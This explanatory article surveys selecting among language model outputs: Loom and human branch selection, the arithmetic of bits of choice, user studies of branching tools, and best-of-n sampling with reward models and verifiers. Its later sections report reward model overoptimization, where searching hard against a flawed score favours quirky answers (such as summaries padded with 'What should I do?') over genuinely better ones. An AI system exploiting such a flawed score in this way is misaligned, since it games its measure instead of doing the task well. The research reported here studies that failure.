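# From human branch selection to automated tree search over language model outputs

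## Sampling, branching and selecting: the basic ideas

A language model is a program that estimates what is likely to follow a piece of text. It can continue the same passage in many ways, so the result depends on both the model and the person or program that chooses among the continuations. Loom, for example, is an interface that generates several continuations at once and keeps them in a tree, and its user steers the text by picking branches. A program can instead generate many complete answers and keep the one with the highest score, or it can score unfinished answers and extend only those that look promising.

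### From probabilities to a tree

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, called the prefix, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (2022), a paper on simulating human survey samples with OpenAI's GPT-3, a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come". Changing "come" to "eat" reverses the two.

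To turn probabilities into text, a program draws one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the prefix, and runs the model again on the longer prefix. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore a product:

P(y₁…y_N | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁…y_{N−1})

Here x is the starting prefix and the y's are the tokens that follow. Suppose "home" has probability 0.4 after "Can you come", "for" has 0.2 after that, and "dinner" has 0.3 after that. Then "home for dinner" has probability 0.024, and about one run in 42 will begin with it. Many programs drop the least likely tokens before each draw, for instance by keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

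Because the draw is random, a second run from the same prefix usually gives a different text. If a writer keeps all the runs and continues each in turn, the texts form a tree with the original prompt at the root, as Reynolds and McDonell (2021) describe in *Multiversal views on language models*. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, treats the tree as the definition of the model. On this view, a language model is a set of probabilities over every string it could produce, and each prefix opens a subtree containing everything the model can write after it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ strings ten tokens long, so any actual tree of samples is a tiny part of the full tree.

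The product rule also explains why choosing a branch steers the text. If a model produces some opening one time in eight, choosing that opening makes every text that begins with it eight times as likely and rules out all others.

Some places in a text are much better for branching than others. Reynolds and McDonell, who built a writing tool around GPT-3, noticed that the model often put more than 99% of the probability on a single token, and forcing a branch there gives incoherent text. They suggested drawing distinct tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold, which produces many branches where the model is uncertain and hardly any where one token dominates.

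### Base models and tuned models

How much a model's outputs vary also depends on how developers trained it. A base model has learned only to predict text. Most developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters like. Chatbots run on the resulting tuned models.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how this further training changes the tree's branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens per step. A model that always chose among k equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of k. Formally, the branching factor is the exponential of the model's entropy per token, where entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuning cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, the drop could be as large as tenfold, from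 12 to 1.2. They report that the findings also hold for the OLMo 2 and Qwen families. They also found that the branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer, in both base and tuned models.

This matters a lot to anyone who steers by selection, since choosing among five nearly identical continuations gives them little control. In *Cyborgism*, a 2023 essay on using language models to extend a researcher's own thinking, Janus, who built Loom, describes working almost exclusively with base models. One reason Janus gives is that the method needs the randomness.

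### Selectors and what they judge

A selector is whatever chooses among continuations. It can be a person, a learned score, an exact check, or the language model itself when a program prompts it to pick the best option.

The learned score often comes from a reward model, which developers train to score text, usually on records of which of two outputs people preferred. An exact check is a verifier, such as a unit test that runs code or a proof checker that goes through a proof line by line. Researchers also train models, called learned verifiers, to predict whether an answer is correct, but these can be wrong in ways that a proof checker cannot.

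To judge unfinished text, a selector needs a value estimate, which is a guess at how well the text will turn out if the model continues it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) defines the true value as the average score of all the completions the model could write, weighted by their probability. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, an opening that the model completes successfully 30% of the time has a value of 0.3. Computing this average exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers estimate it by sampling some completions or by training a model on the results of such samples.

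*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a different standard. Its idealized "process verifier" outputs yes or no depending on whether a prefix can still become an acceptable text. The two standards can give very different results. For example, a prefix with one acceptable ending in a million passes the yes-or-no test, but its value is close to zero.

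### The arithmetic of choice

The information a choice supplies is measured in bits. Choosing one of n equally likely options supplies log₂(n) bits, so choosing one of two supplies 1 bit, one of four supplies 2 bits, and one of five supplies about 2.32 bits. If the options are not equally likely, choosing one with probability p supplies log₂(1/p) bits, so approving a token that had a 99% probability supplies less than 0.02 bits.

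Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) applies the same unit, the bit, to results. The measure is log₂ of the number of possible outcomes divided by the number at least as good as the one achieved. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second-best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good.

Suppose a document has 20 branch points. At each one, the model offers five equally likely continuations, each a sentence or two long, and the selector picks one. The model has to generate 100 short samples, and the selector's choices supply 20 × log₂(5), or about 46 bits. If the selector could only accept or reject whole documents, getting the same text would take an average of 5²⁰ drafts, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, because a random draft takes the wanted branch at all 20 points with probability 1/5²⁰.

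Botta and colleagues prove the same result for a smaller case, in which a model writes D random binary digits and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Redrawing whole strings takes 2ᴰ × D calls to the model on average, while checking each digit as it arrives takes 2D. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

Rohatgi and colleagues give a general rule for the number of samples each method needs. For redrawing whole texts, it depends on how many times likelier the wanted text must become over its full length. Stepwise selection instead depends on the largest such ratio at any single step, multiplied by the number of steps. In the 20-branch example, the ratio is 5²⁰ for the whole document and 5 for each step, and 5 × 20 gives the 100 samples for stepwise selection.

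The figure of 5²⁰ somewhat overstates the advantage of stepwise selection, because it is the number of drafts needed to reproduce every single choice. A reader might be content with any document that is equally good overall. Suppose the quality of each passage varies independently along a bell curve, and the quality of the document is the sum. Taking the best of five random passages at each of the 20 points then gives a document about 5.2 standard deviations better than the average draft. Roughly one draft in ten million is that good, which is 23 bits on Yudkowsky's measure rather than 46. Finding one by sampling whole drafts would still take about ten million drafts, far more than the 100 short samples used in stepwise selection.

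Counts of human choices are also usually too high because a person's choices are partly predictable. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, the writer Gwern adds up the decisions behind one illustration made with the image generator Midjourney. Five to ten rounds of picking the best of four images come to at most 20 bits, and the prompt, style settings and edits bring the total to at most 65. Gwern treats these figures as upper bounds because of that predictability. Some of the bits also came from rejecting malformed images, which a better generator would not have produced.

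### When the opening misleads

The 20-branch example assumes that the selector can judge unfinished text and can judge each step separately from the others.

Judging unfinished text can lead a selector to discard the more promising branch. Suppose a selector is choosing between two openings for a short detective story. One is a striking paragraph about a body in a sealed room, but the model rarely generates an explanation of how the body got there, and only 1% of completions have an ending that works. The other is a dull paragraph about a borrowed umbrella, and 30% of its completions have a working ending. A selector that judges the openings by how they read will choose the sealed room, and careful selection at later branch points cannot recover the other opening. Ten complete drafts from the sealed-room opening have about a 10% chance of including a working ending. If the selector instead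 waited and read five complete drafts from each opening, the chance would be about 84%.

A common way to force a model's output into a required format is to rule out, at each step, every token that would break the format. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that this method picks tokens using only local information, so it can pick ones that lead to a dead end.

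Botta and colleagues construct an extreme version, in which every opening looks equally good but only one leads to a correct answer. A model writes D − 1 random binary digits and then a final digit that makes the number of ones odd, except after one secret sequence, when the final digit makes it even. The task is to get an even number of ones. Partial strings reveal nothing about the secret sequence, so a program without a process verifier can do little better than try sequences one by one, and the number of calls grows like 2ᴰ⁻¹. With a perfect process verifier, the task becomes easy.

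Real value estimates fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) had two small models solve mathematics problems step by step, keeping only the few partial solutions that a learned verifier ranked highest. They compared this guided search with drawing whole solutions independently, and counted a problem as solved if any final solution was right. With one solution per problem, guided search was ahead, in some settings by more than 20 percentage points. With 32, it was behind, by roughly 20 to 30 points on the harder of the two standard problem sets.

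To find out why, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and checked whether any completion reached the right answer. In one form of the guided search, between 77% and 89% of the failures involved a step at which the verifier discarded all the viable partial solutions. The comparison is a little unfair to guided search because it assumes that someone can identify the one right answer among 32, but this assumption doesn't affect the diagnosis of the failures.

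Small errors can also cause problems. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random and must avoid c. Suppose the value estimate is exact, except that it overrates any string ending in a by 10%. At each step the program then picks a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. Over 10,000 letters it writes about 5,240 a's, where correct sampling would give 5,000, plus or minus about 50. Every string is still acceptable, but the mix of strings is far from what correct sampling would produce. They prove that this damage grows with the square root of the length until the output has little to do with the target. To correct for this, they let the program backtrack, erasing text at random with probabilities that depend on the same imperfect estimates.

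Judging steps separately fails when the value of one step depends on another. For example, a clue in a detective story is worth including only if the solution uses it, so the best clue and the best solution may not fit together if they are chosen separately.

### What selection cannot reach

Even a perfect selector can only choose from what the model produces. A continuation with probability p turns up about once in 1/p draws, so each further bit of selection, which halves p, doubles the expected number of samples. Ten bits take about a thousand samples, and twenty about a million. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021) applies the same argument to looking for collaborators, where testing everyone on Earth would supply only about 34 bits.

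Selecting in steps avoids the doubling only if the wanted continuation is reasonably common at every step. If it has a probability of one in 10,000 at a single branch point, five samples will miss it 99.95% of the time. Yu and colleagues saw this problem in the remaining 11% to 23% of failures, where the model had at some step produced no viable partial solution for the verifier to keep.

A person choosing between branches can type the missing words, while a program that only ranks what it receives cannot. The two probably also differ in what they can judge from an unfinished text and in how many options they can get through. *Cyborgism* argues for software that leaves all the steering to a human, but it also warns that people will be tempted to collect data on that steering and automate it. This raises the question of whether tools built for human selectors hasten their replacement.

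## Steering a language model by choosing branches by hand

Loom grew out of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that was the only public way to use GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. Janus spent hours a day in it and soon stopped treating it as a game. In a personal account at the end of *Cyborgism*, Janus describes letting the model write and interrupting only rarely, to make small edits or press "retry", which generated a new version of the last passage in about 15 seconds.

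The first version was usually far worse than the best of several, so retrying was worthwhile. Retrying also produced several good versions of the same passage, which Janus had to store elsewhere because AI Dungeon didn't support branching. Janus kept the spare versions in linked Google Docs and later in a tree on a canvas app. Going back to an old branch meant copying text from several places.

The next tool was a web app that ran many AI Dungeon games at once through automated browsers. It showed up to a dozen continuations side by side, and Janus could edit the whole text as one document. Loom, which kept the branches in a tree, followed once Janus had direct access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. The name came from GPT-3, which had a character in one story mention a "Loom of Time" and, in a later branch, wrote an operating manual for it.

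With the web app, the writing improved so much that Janus almost believed AI Dungeon had switched to a stronger model, though it hadn't. The improvement probably came from the accumulating effects of selection. A language model tends to continue good prose with good prose, so if a reader keeps the best of twelve paragraphs, the next twelve samples start from a better text than the model would have written alone. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a May 2023 guide to this way of working, similarly notes that each choice a user makes when pruning changes the text the model continues from, even if the user types nothing after the first prompt.

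### One working cycle

Janus calls the method "manual iterative rejection sampling". Rejection sampling means drawing samples and throwing them away until one meets a standard. Here a person applies the standard, and does so again at every branch point. One cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The user asks for several continuations of the text so far.
2. The user reads them and picks one, or asks for more if none is good enough.
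3. The user chooses the next branch point, which doesn't have to be the end of the chosen continuation. If its first two sentences are good and the third is not, the user can cut it after the second and branch from there.
4. The user edits where that is quicker than sampling again. Janus often types only half a sentence or a single word and lets the model carry on.
5. If a branch goes stale, the user returns to an earlier point and tries another.

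The commands socketteer lists in *loom*, the tool's GitHub page, closely follow this cycle. A user can split a passage where they click, merge it with the previous one, or attach it to a different parent. Saving an edit as a "sibling" keeps the original wording as a separate branch. Another command steps through "counterfactual tokens", the alternatives to a token the model wrote.

Janus usually generates fewer than five continuations per branch point but sometimes more than 100, and the branch points are usually no more than a paragraph apart. Janus keeps sampling until a continuation is good enough, so the number varies. Five samples correspond to a standard that about one continuation in five meets (about 2.3 bits), and 100 samples to a standard that about one in 100 meets (about 6.6 bits). The largest tree Janus made this way has about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch is about 300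 pages, or 3% of the total.

Other users vary the number of continuations by depth. *The Compleat Cybornaut* reports that participants in AI Safety Camp, a research program, tried generating 5–10 near the start of a tree and fewer than three a few levels down. This gives them variety while the direction of the text is still open and leaves less to read later.

The guide also covers temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If there are only two options, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the less likely one comes up about one time in 80 at a temperature of 0.5 and about one time in five at 1.5. Users found that values from 0.5 to just above 1 worked best and that most text above 1.5 was gibberish. This makes sense because a real vocabulary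 has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, so slightly raising the probability of each makes drawing a bad one much more likely.

Shorter continuations give the user more chances to step in, but they cost more because each request sends the whole text to the model again. Extending a 3,000-token text by 200 tokens takes 3,000 tokens of input in one request, but 30,900 in ten requests of 20 tokens each. Many providers now charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the added cost.

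### Choosing for quality and choosing for direction

The person at a branch point may be doing two different jobs. Take this opening: "The lighthouse keeper opened the letter and read it twice." Suppose the model offers three continuations:

- "It was from the harbor board. The light would go dark on the first of March, and a man would come for the keys."
- "It was in his own handwriting, and the date at the top was next spring."
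- "The letter it was from his sister and she was wanting to sell the house, the house of their mother."

A reader who selects for quality rejects the third continuation and has little reason to prefer the first to the second. Selecting for direction means choosing by where the story goes. The first continuation leads to a job loss, the second to a ghost story, and the third to a family quarrel. A writer who wants the quarrel should take the third, even though it is clumsy, and fix the grammar by hand.

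Sampling several continuations and discarding the unwanted ones can steer a text toward any property that varies between them, including what happens in the story. Janus reports using this method to steer texts precisely with very little typing, but also reports that each round of choices could control only a limited amount.

Steering a text by selecting branches is slow when the writer already knows what should happen. If only one continuation in 50 mentions a sister, finding one takes about 50 samples, while typing "It was from his sister" takes a few seconds. Selection is more useful when the writer hasn't decided what should happen, because the model may produce an idea the writer hadn't thought of, such as a letter from the future. Janus almost always expected the purpose of a text to change along the way. Someone who works like this can't write down the goal beforehand and give it to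 a program.

### Uncertain futures and an uncertain present

Reynolds and McDonell worked out much of the reasoning behind this kind of interface in 2021. Their GPT-3 writing tool had Loom's main features, including a linear reading view, a tree view, chapters and bookmarks.

They distinguish two reasons why continuations differ: uncertainty about what happens next in a given situation ("dynamic multiplicity") and uncertainty about what the situation already is ("interpretational multiplicity"). The lighthouse sentence has both. The letter's contents are already fixed when the story opens, but the text hasn't revealed them, and they are different in each of the three continuations. Even when the contents are known, what the keeper does after reading the letter is uncertain.

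This means writers can also use sampling to find gaps in a draft. If a mentor is a traitor in half the continuations and a friend in the other half, the draft leaves the mentor's loyalty ambiguous, and the writer can decide whether to settle it or leave readers guessing. Reynolds and McDonell found that the same property helped with long stories, even though GPT-3 could process only a limited amount of text at a time. The text within that limit often implied the earlier events outside it, so some continuations were consistent with those events and the writer could pick one.

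A simple program branches after every fixed number of tokens, even where only one continuation is likely. Reynolds and McDonell's adaptive branching avoids this by drawing different next tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold, with one branch for each token. With a threshold of 0.8, "Once upon a" gets one branch because "time" alone passes the threshold. After "The lighthouse keeper opened the", the model might give "door" a probability of 0.35, "letter" 0.25, "window" 0.15 and "hatch" 0.10. If the program draws them in that order, it stops at 0.85 with four branches.

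The rule automates the choice of branch point only approximately. A model may give "big" and "large" similar probabilities when the choice makes no difference to the story. It may also give a probability near 1 to a word that the writer would like to change. Janus picks branch points by judging what is at stake in the text, which the model's probabilities don't measure.

Reynolds and McDonell also let a passage have several parents, so that separate branches can lead to the same event. Ordinary sampling never joins branches, because each new continuation extends a single prefix. The writer has to join them and make sure that the shared passage fits each history. Reynolds and McDonell wanted such features partly to encourage people to take a more active role.

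Reynolds and McDonell worried that users would become passive. In their tests, when an interface made generating text easy and changing it hard, people relied almost entirely on the model's words and on the tree the program generated. They grant that this can be fun, like a text adventure, and an efficient way to explore what-ifs. But they wanted the user and the model to influence each other, so they worked on easier editing, notes that sit outside the tree, and modes that separate exploratory branches from the main story.

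*Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a paper on writing assistants, supports part of this concern. It warns that long AI completions can turn a writer into someone who approves text, and recommends suggestions of about one sentence. Writers in its study used roughly 28–30% of the AI's text. Judged quality held steady, but the writers felt less ownership of the text.

Janus writes very little by hand, which looks like the passive pattern in the warning, yet describes close control over the result. Choosing among several options for each paragraph is probably much more active than approving one long draft, even if the person types nothing in either case.

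### Loom-like tools in use

Loom can run models on the user's computer. Its setup instructions use a base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as the example, which suits Loom users, who tend to prefer base models. There are now several related tools. SourcePulse's *loom by cosmicoptima* describes a version for the note-taking program Obsidian, in which a keystroke generates several continuations from the cursor and the tree appears in a sidebar. SourcePulse counts 303 stars for it on GitHub, so its community is still fairly small. *The Compleat Cybornaut* also lists Worldspider, an extension for the code editor VS Code, and Bonsai, a successor to Loom owned by the AI company Conjecture.

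A larger group of tools adds branches to ordinary chat. *ChatGraPhT* (2025) includes a prototype that lets a user return to any earlier answer and ask something new. The model then receives only the messages on the path from the start of the conversation to the new question. Branches in such tools usually differ because the user asked different questions, whereas in Loom they can also differ because the program samples several continuations of the same prefix.

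### What early users reported

The first evidence is positive but thin. Reynolds and McDonell had five beta users, who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3. Three of them reported a sense of creative freedom they had not previously imagined. Reynolds and McDonell did not compare their tool with another or have the stories judged independently.

Janus's account is richer, but it comes from one very committed user, who also built Loom. Janus used GPT-3 to explore ideas about AI alignment, draft posts from outlines and simulate discussions between researchers, but concluded that it had not been much direct help with alignment research. Janus attributes this to the weakness of the model and the difficulty of the field.

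The benefits Janus does claim are indirect. Hours of sampling taught Janus how language models behave. In 2020, Janus wrote about why asking a model to reason in steps improves its answers, about two years before the technique became widely known. The sampling also helped Janus notice how uniform the outputs of tuned models are. This is plausible, since someone who reads many continuations of the same text sees what varies and what doesn't, which a chat user reading one answer at a time would miss. But these benefits are better evidence for Loom as a way to study models than as a way to get research done. The essay concedes that much of the evidence for its program is anecdotal.

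### Branching in everyday chat

In *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people a chat tool called CanvasConvo for five days. The tool showed each conversation both as a normal chat and as a map of branches. Participants sent and received 1,225 messages and made 79 branches, about one for every 16 messages. No branch went more than two levels deep. These figures may overstate how much people branch by choice, because everyone had to complete an opening task that encouraged branching.

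Participants liked the tool, and 96% found it easy to revisit earlier parts of a conversation, but they still worked mainly through chat. One person never got used to the map and kept scrolling, and another said, "I didn't know what the branch knows and what it doesn't know." Participants also had trouble recombining branches, and one wanted a way to merge two ideas. Reynolds and McDonell had built merging tools five years earlier. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether branching improved anyone's work, but it does suggest that Janus's habit of branching at every paragraph is unusual.

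Branching can help even when nobody is selecting among samples. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) compared linear and branched conversations about programming in 30 scenarios and scored the model's answers. Branching improved the scores in 20 scenarios, made no measurable difference in nine and slightly lowered them in one. The gains came from leaving abandoned ideas out of the context. In a linear chat, the model still sees all of those ideas when it answers the last question, and it can mix up two incompatible designs. Users may therefore like branching tools partly for reasons that have little to do with choosing among continuations.

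### The MIT multiverse study

In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a tree built from ideas instead of random samples. Each branch point is a question with written options. For "Should we fear death?", one question is whether death is annihilation or a transition to something else. The user picks an option at each question until they reach an answer. They can also start from an answer and trace the decisions behind it.

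AI agents build the whole tree in advance. One agent writes it, a second checks it for problems such as missing or overlapping options, and a third fixes them. An expert in each field helped set the standards. The trees average 60 decisions and 140 answers in philosophy, and 464 decisions and 632 answers in poetry.

Fifteen students took part, five in each of three fields. All of them used a more familiar method first and the tree second.

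In philosophy, students developed a position with ChatGPT for up to 20 minutes and wrote a short essay. They then explored the tree for up to 20 minutes and revised their essays. One student reversed their answer, arguing that identical and indistinguishable things do not differ. Another restructured the essay, two changed a definition or a conclusion, and one only added open questions.

The alignment group decided how an AI assistant should respond to a difficult request, such as one for help with cheating on an exam. They spent about ten minutes ranking four ready-made answers, then about 35 minutes marking paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. Two students changed their ideal answer, two kept a refusal but added a reason or an offer of help, and one kept the same answer but added three considerations. One student noticed that a single bad assumption had spoiled everything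 below it and asked to mark that whole part of the tree as bad in one step. Three students became more confident in their views and two became less confident.

In the poetry task, five students gathered material for a poem, spending about 20 minutes with each tool. None said they had learned anything about poetry from ChatGPT, while four said they had learned something from the tree. One of the four, after repeatedly seeing the same habits in AI poems, could finally name what they disliked, such as the use of the second person and the line breaks. The fifth student felt cluttered by too much inspiration, and another objected that ideas were "being shoved into my brain". The tree accepted no input after the theme, so a student who disliked what it offered could only look elsewhere in it. This is close to the passive design that Reynolds and McDonell warned about.

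The fixed order makes these results hard to interpret. Every student had already worked on the problem before using the tree, and people often revise an essay when given another half hour. A third session with ChatGPT might have produced changes too, although one philosophy student guessed that getting the same benefit from ChatGPT would take about ten times the work. The alignment students also spent more than three times as long with the tree as with the ranking. Ye and colleagues relied on the students' own accounts of the changes, so nobody judged whether the revised work was better.

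### A controlled comparison

*NarrativeLoom* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest experiment of this kind. In its system, ten AI "personas", each with its own genre, propose the next event in a story. The user picks a proposal and edits it if necessary, and the system expands it into 800–1,000 words. Despite its name, the system is not a version of Loom. Fifty people each spent 20 minutes writing a story this way and 20 minutes writing one with a chatbot running the same model. The order varied between participants, which removes the main weakness of the MIT design.

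Users rated NarrativeLoom higher than the chatbot for the diversity of its ideas, at 4.08 out of 5 compared with 3.66. The chatbot scored somewhat higher on coherence, at 4.20 compared with 3.88, but neither this difference nor those in novelty, usability and engagement were statistically significant. Four professional writers showed a much clearer preference. They compared 20 pairs of stories, with two writers judging each pair, and preferred the NarrativeLoom story in 38 of 40 judgments. On a 14-point test of creative writing, NarrativeLoom's stories averaged 9.72 and the chatbot's 5.00.

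Several things besides human choice could explain the large gap. NarrativeLoom's stories were about 3,800 words long, compared with 1,900 for the chatbot's, because the system automatically expanded every event into a full scene. That alone could account for much of the richer detail and dialogue that the experts praised. The ten genre prompts also gave the model more varied instructions than the chatbot received. Ma and colleagues also excluded people who spent less than 20 minutes with the systems or finished fewer than two events in NarrativeLoom, which may have removed some who disliked it. Of the 94 people who passed the opening test, 50 remained.

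To measure what the person's choices contributed, an experiment would have to keep the ten personas and the automatic expansion but let a program pick the events, at random or by a score. Ma and colleagues did not run this experiment.

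## Best-of-n: a reward model picks among finished answers

The simplest way to replace a human selector with a program is best-of-n sampling, which generates n complete answers to the same prompt and returns the one the program scores highest. Because the program scores only finished text, it can't discard a dull opening that would have led to a good ending. But this requires generating n full answers, and the result depends on how good the scoring is.

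### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model gives each answer a number, r, and developers usually train it so that these numbers predict which of two answers a person will prefer. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, and training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. If three people in four prefer A, the average penalty is lowest when A scores ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions and penalties unchanged because they depend only on the differences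 between scores.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models this way on about 64,800 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a language model that could already write summaries and added a layer that outputs a single number. On news articles, which were not in the reward model's training data, the larger version agreed with human labelers 66.5% of the time, about as often as two labelers agreed with each other (66.9%).

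It also had some odd weaknesses. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the new version higher in only about two-thirds of cases, while other people preferred it in about three-quarters. Stiennon and colleagues then added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. A smaller reward model scored the altered summary higher about two-thirds of the time. Such a flaw does little harm when the program scores one or two ordinary summaries, but it matters more when the program searches thousands for the highest score.

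### Early uses

Stiennon and colleagues used their reward model mainly for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce high-scoring outputs. They used best-of-n to test the score, with n as high as 2,048. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. As n grew, the summaries picked by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those picked by the reward models.

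In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to school mathematics. They wrote GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that a bright middle school student should be able to solve. For each training problem, they had a model write 100 solutions and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those marks. On new problems, the first model again wrote 100 solutions, and the program returned the one the verifier rated highest. This improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

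A small verifier paired with a large solution-writing model did much better than the reverse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the verifier may often rely on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. The training labels could also mislead it, since some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser, also used best-of-n. Its developers devised a way to measure the effect of n without running a new experiment for each value. They generated one large pool of answers and averaged the results over all possible subsets of size n. Later studies of best-of-n have relied on this method.

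### Majority voting

Majority voting also generates many responses to one prompt, but it doesn't score them. It extracts the final answer from each response and returns the most common one. This works for a math problem, where many solutions can end in the same number, but not directly for a short story, because no two drafts will match.

Majority voting and best-of-n also fail in different ways. Suppose a model gives the right answer, 18, in 30% of its solutions, and its wrong answers are scattered so that none appears more than 10% of the time. With enough samples, majority voting will almost always return 18, even though most of the solutions are wrong. But if 30% are still right and 45% make the same mistake and end in 24, more samples make majority voting more likely to return 24. Best-of-n with a perfect verifier would find a correct solution among ten samples about 97% of the time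 in both cases. With a poor verifier, it could return a wrong answer that appeared only once.

Cobbe and colleagues combined the methods by taking a majority vote among only the solutions that the verifier ranked highest. A single solution with a mistakenly high score then has less influence, and the many low-ranked solutions have none.

### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-n doesn't change the model, but it does change how likely each answer is to reach the user. Researchers usually measure the change by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, they take the logarithm of its probability under selection divided by its probability in a single draw. They then average this over the answers that selection returns. For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple limit:

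KL ≤ ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| n | Limit in nats | Limit in bits | log₂(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.17 | 2.32 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 5.22 | 6.64 |

The formula follows from ranking each answer by u, the share of the model's answers that score lower. An answer with rank u wins only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could win, so selection multiplies the answer's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives ln(n) − (n − 1)/n.

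Only an answer at the very top becomes n times as likely. With n = 5, an answer that beats 80% of the others becomes about twice as likely, and a median answer becomes about a third as likely. A median answer is still picked when the other four draws are worse.

The shift is smaller than log₂(n) bits because some of the information about which answer won concerns the particular batch, and the reader sees only the winning text. With five answers, identifying the winner takes 2.32 bits. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the same reasoning in a proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If the batch is known, picking the winner instead of a random member gives a divergence of exactly ln(n), and discarding the information about the batch can't increase it. In the earlier example of 20 branch points with five options each, the choices supply about 46 bits. If a score determined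 every choice, the distribution of finished documents would shift by at most about 23 bits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most double the probability of the good output, however large n is, so the divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model is very unlikely to produce the same answer twice in a batch. This usually holds for long answers, but it can fail for short answers from a tuned model whose outputs vary little.

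Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner beats a fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the same score. If the program drew n + 1 answers, each would be equally likely to score highest, so the extra one would be the best once in n + 1 times. The limit is 83% for n = 5 and 99% for n = 100, so most of the gain comes from the first few samples, at least if the score is accurate.

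### What happens when the score is wrong

Overoptimization means selecting so strongly for an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained models heavily to maximize an early reward model's scores, which eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human. They used its preferences to train smaller "proxy" reward models, picked answers by the proxy, and checked the gold score of the winners. For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve:

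R = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score rises, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gold score peaks at n = 100, the whole gain on this curve is lost when d doubles. That requires four times the divergence, or about five million samples. Someone choosing among five or ten drafts is unlikely to get that far.

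Larger proxies and more training data both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. Aouad and colleagues studied the effect of data more closely, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root only from about 2.5 to 3.6. Their theory also implies that n, the number of answers worth sampling, grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

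Random noise in the score explains part of the problem. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and the two have equal variance, only half of any improvement in score is an improvement in quality. But as Gao and colleagues point out, ordinary noise would slow the gains in quality, not reverse them. A decline in quality must have another cause, such as rare answers whose scores are badly wrong.

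### Coverage and the pessimistic algorithm

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time. The reward model gives right answers a score of 1 and wrong answers 0, except that one answer in 1,000 is wrong but has a quirk that earns it 1.01. Best-of-n picks the highest score, however small the margin, so it succeeds only if the batch contains a right answer and no quirky one. The chance of this is 10% with one sample, 65% with ten and 95% with about 45. After that it falls, to 90% with 100 samples and 37% with 1,000.

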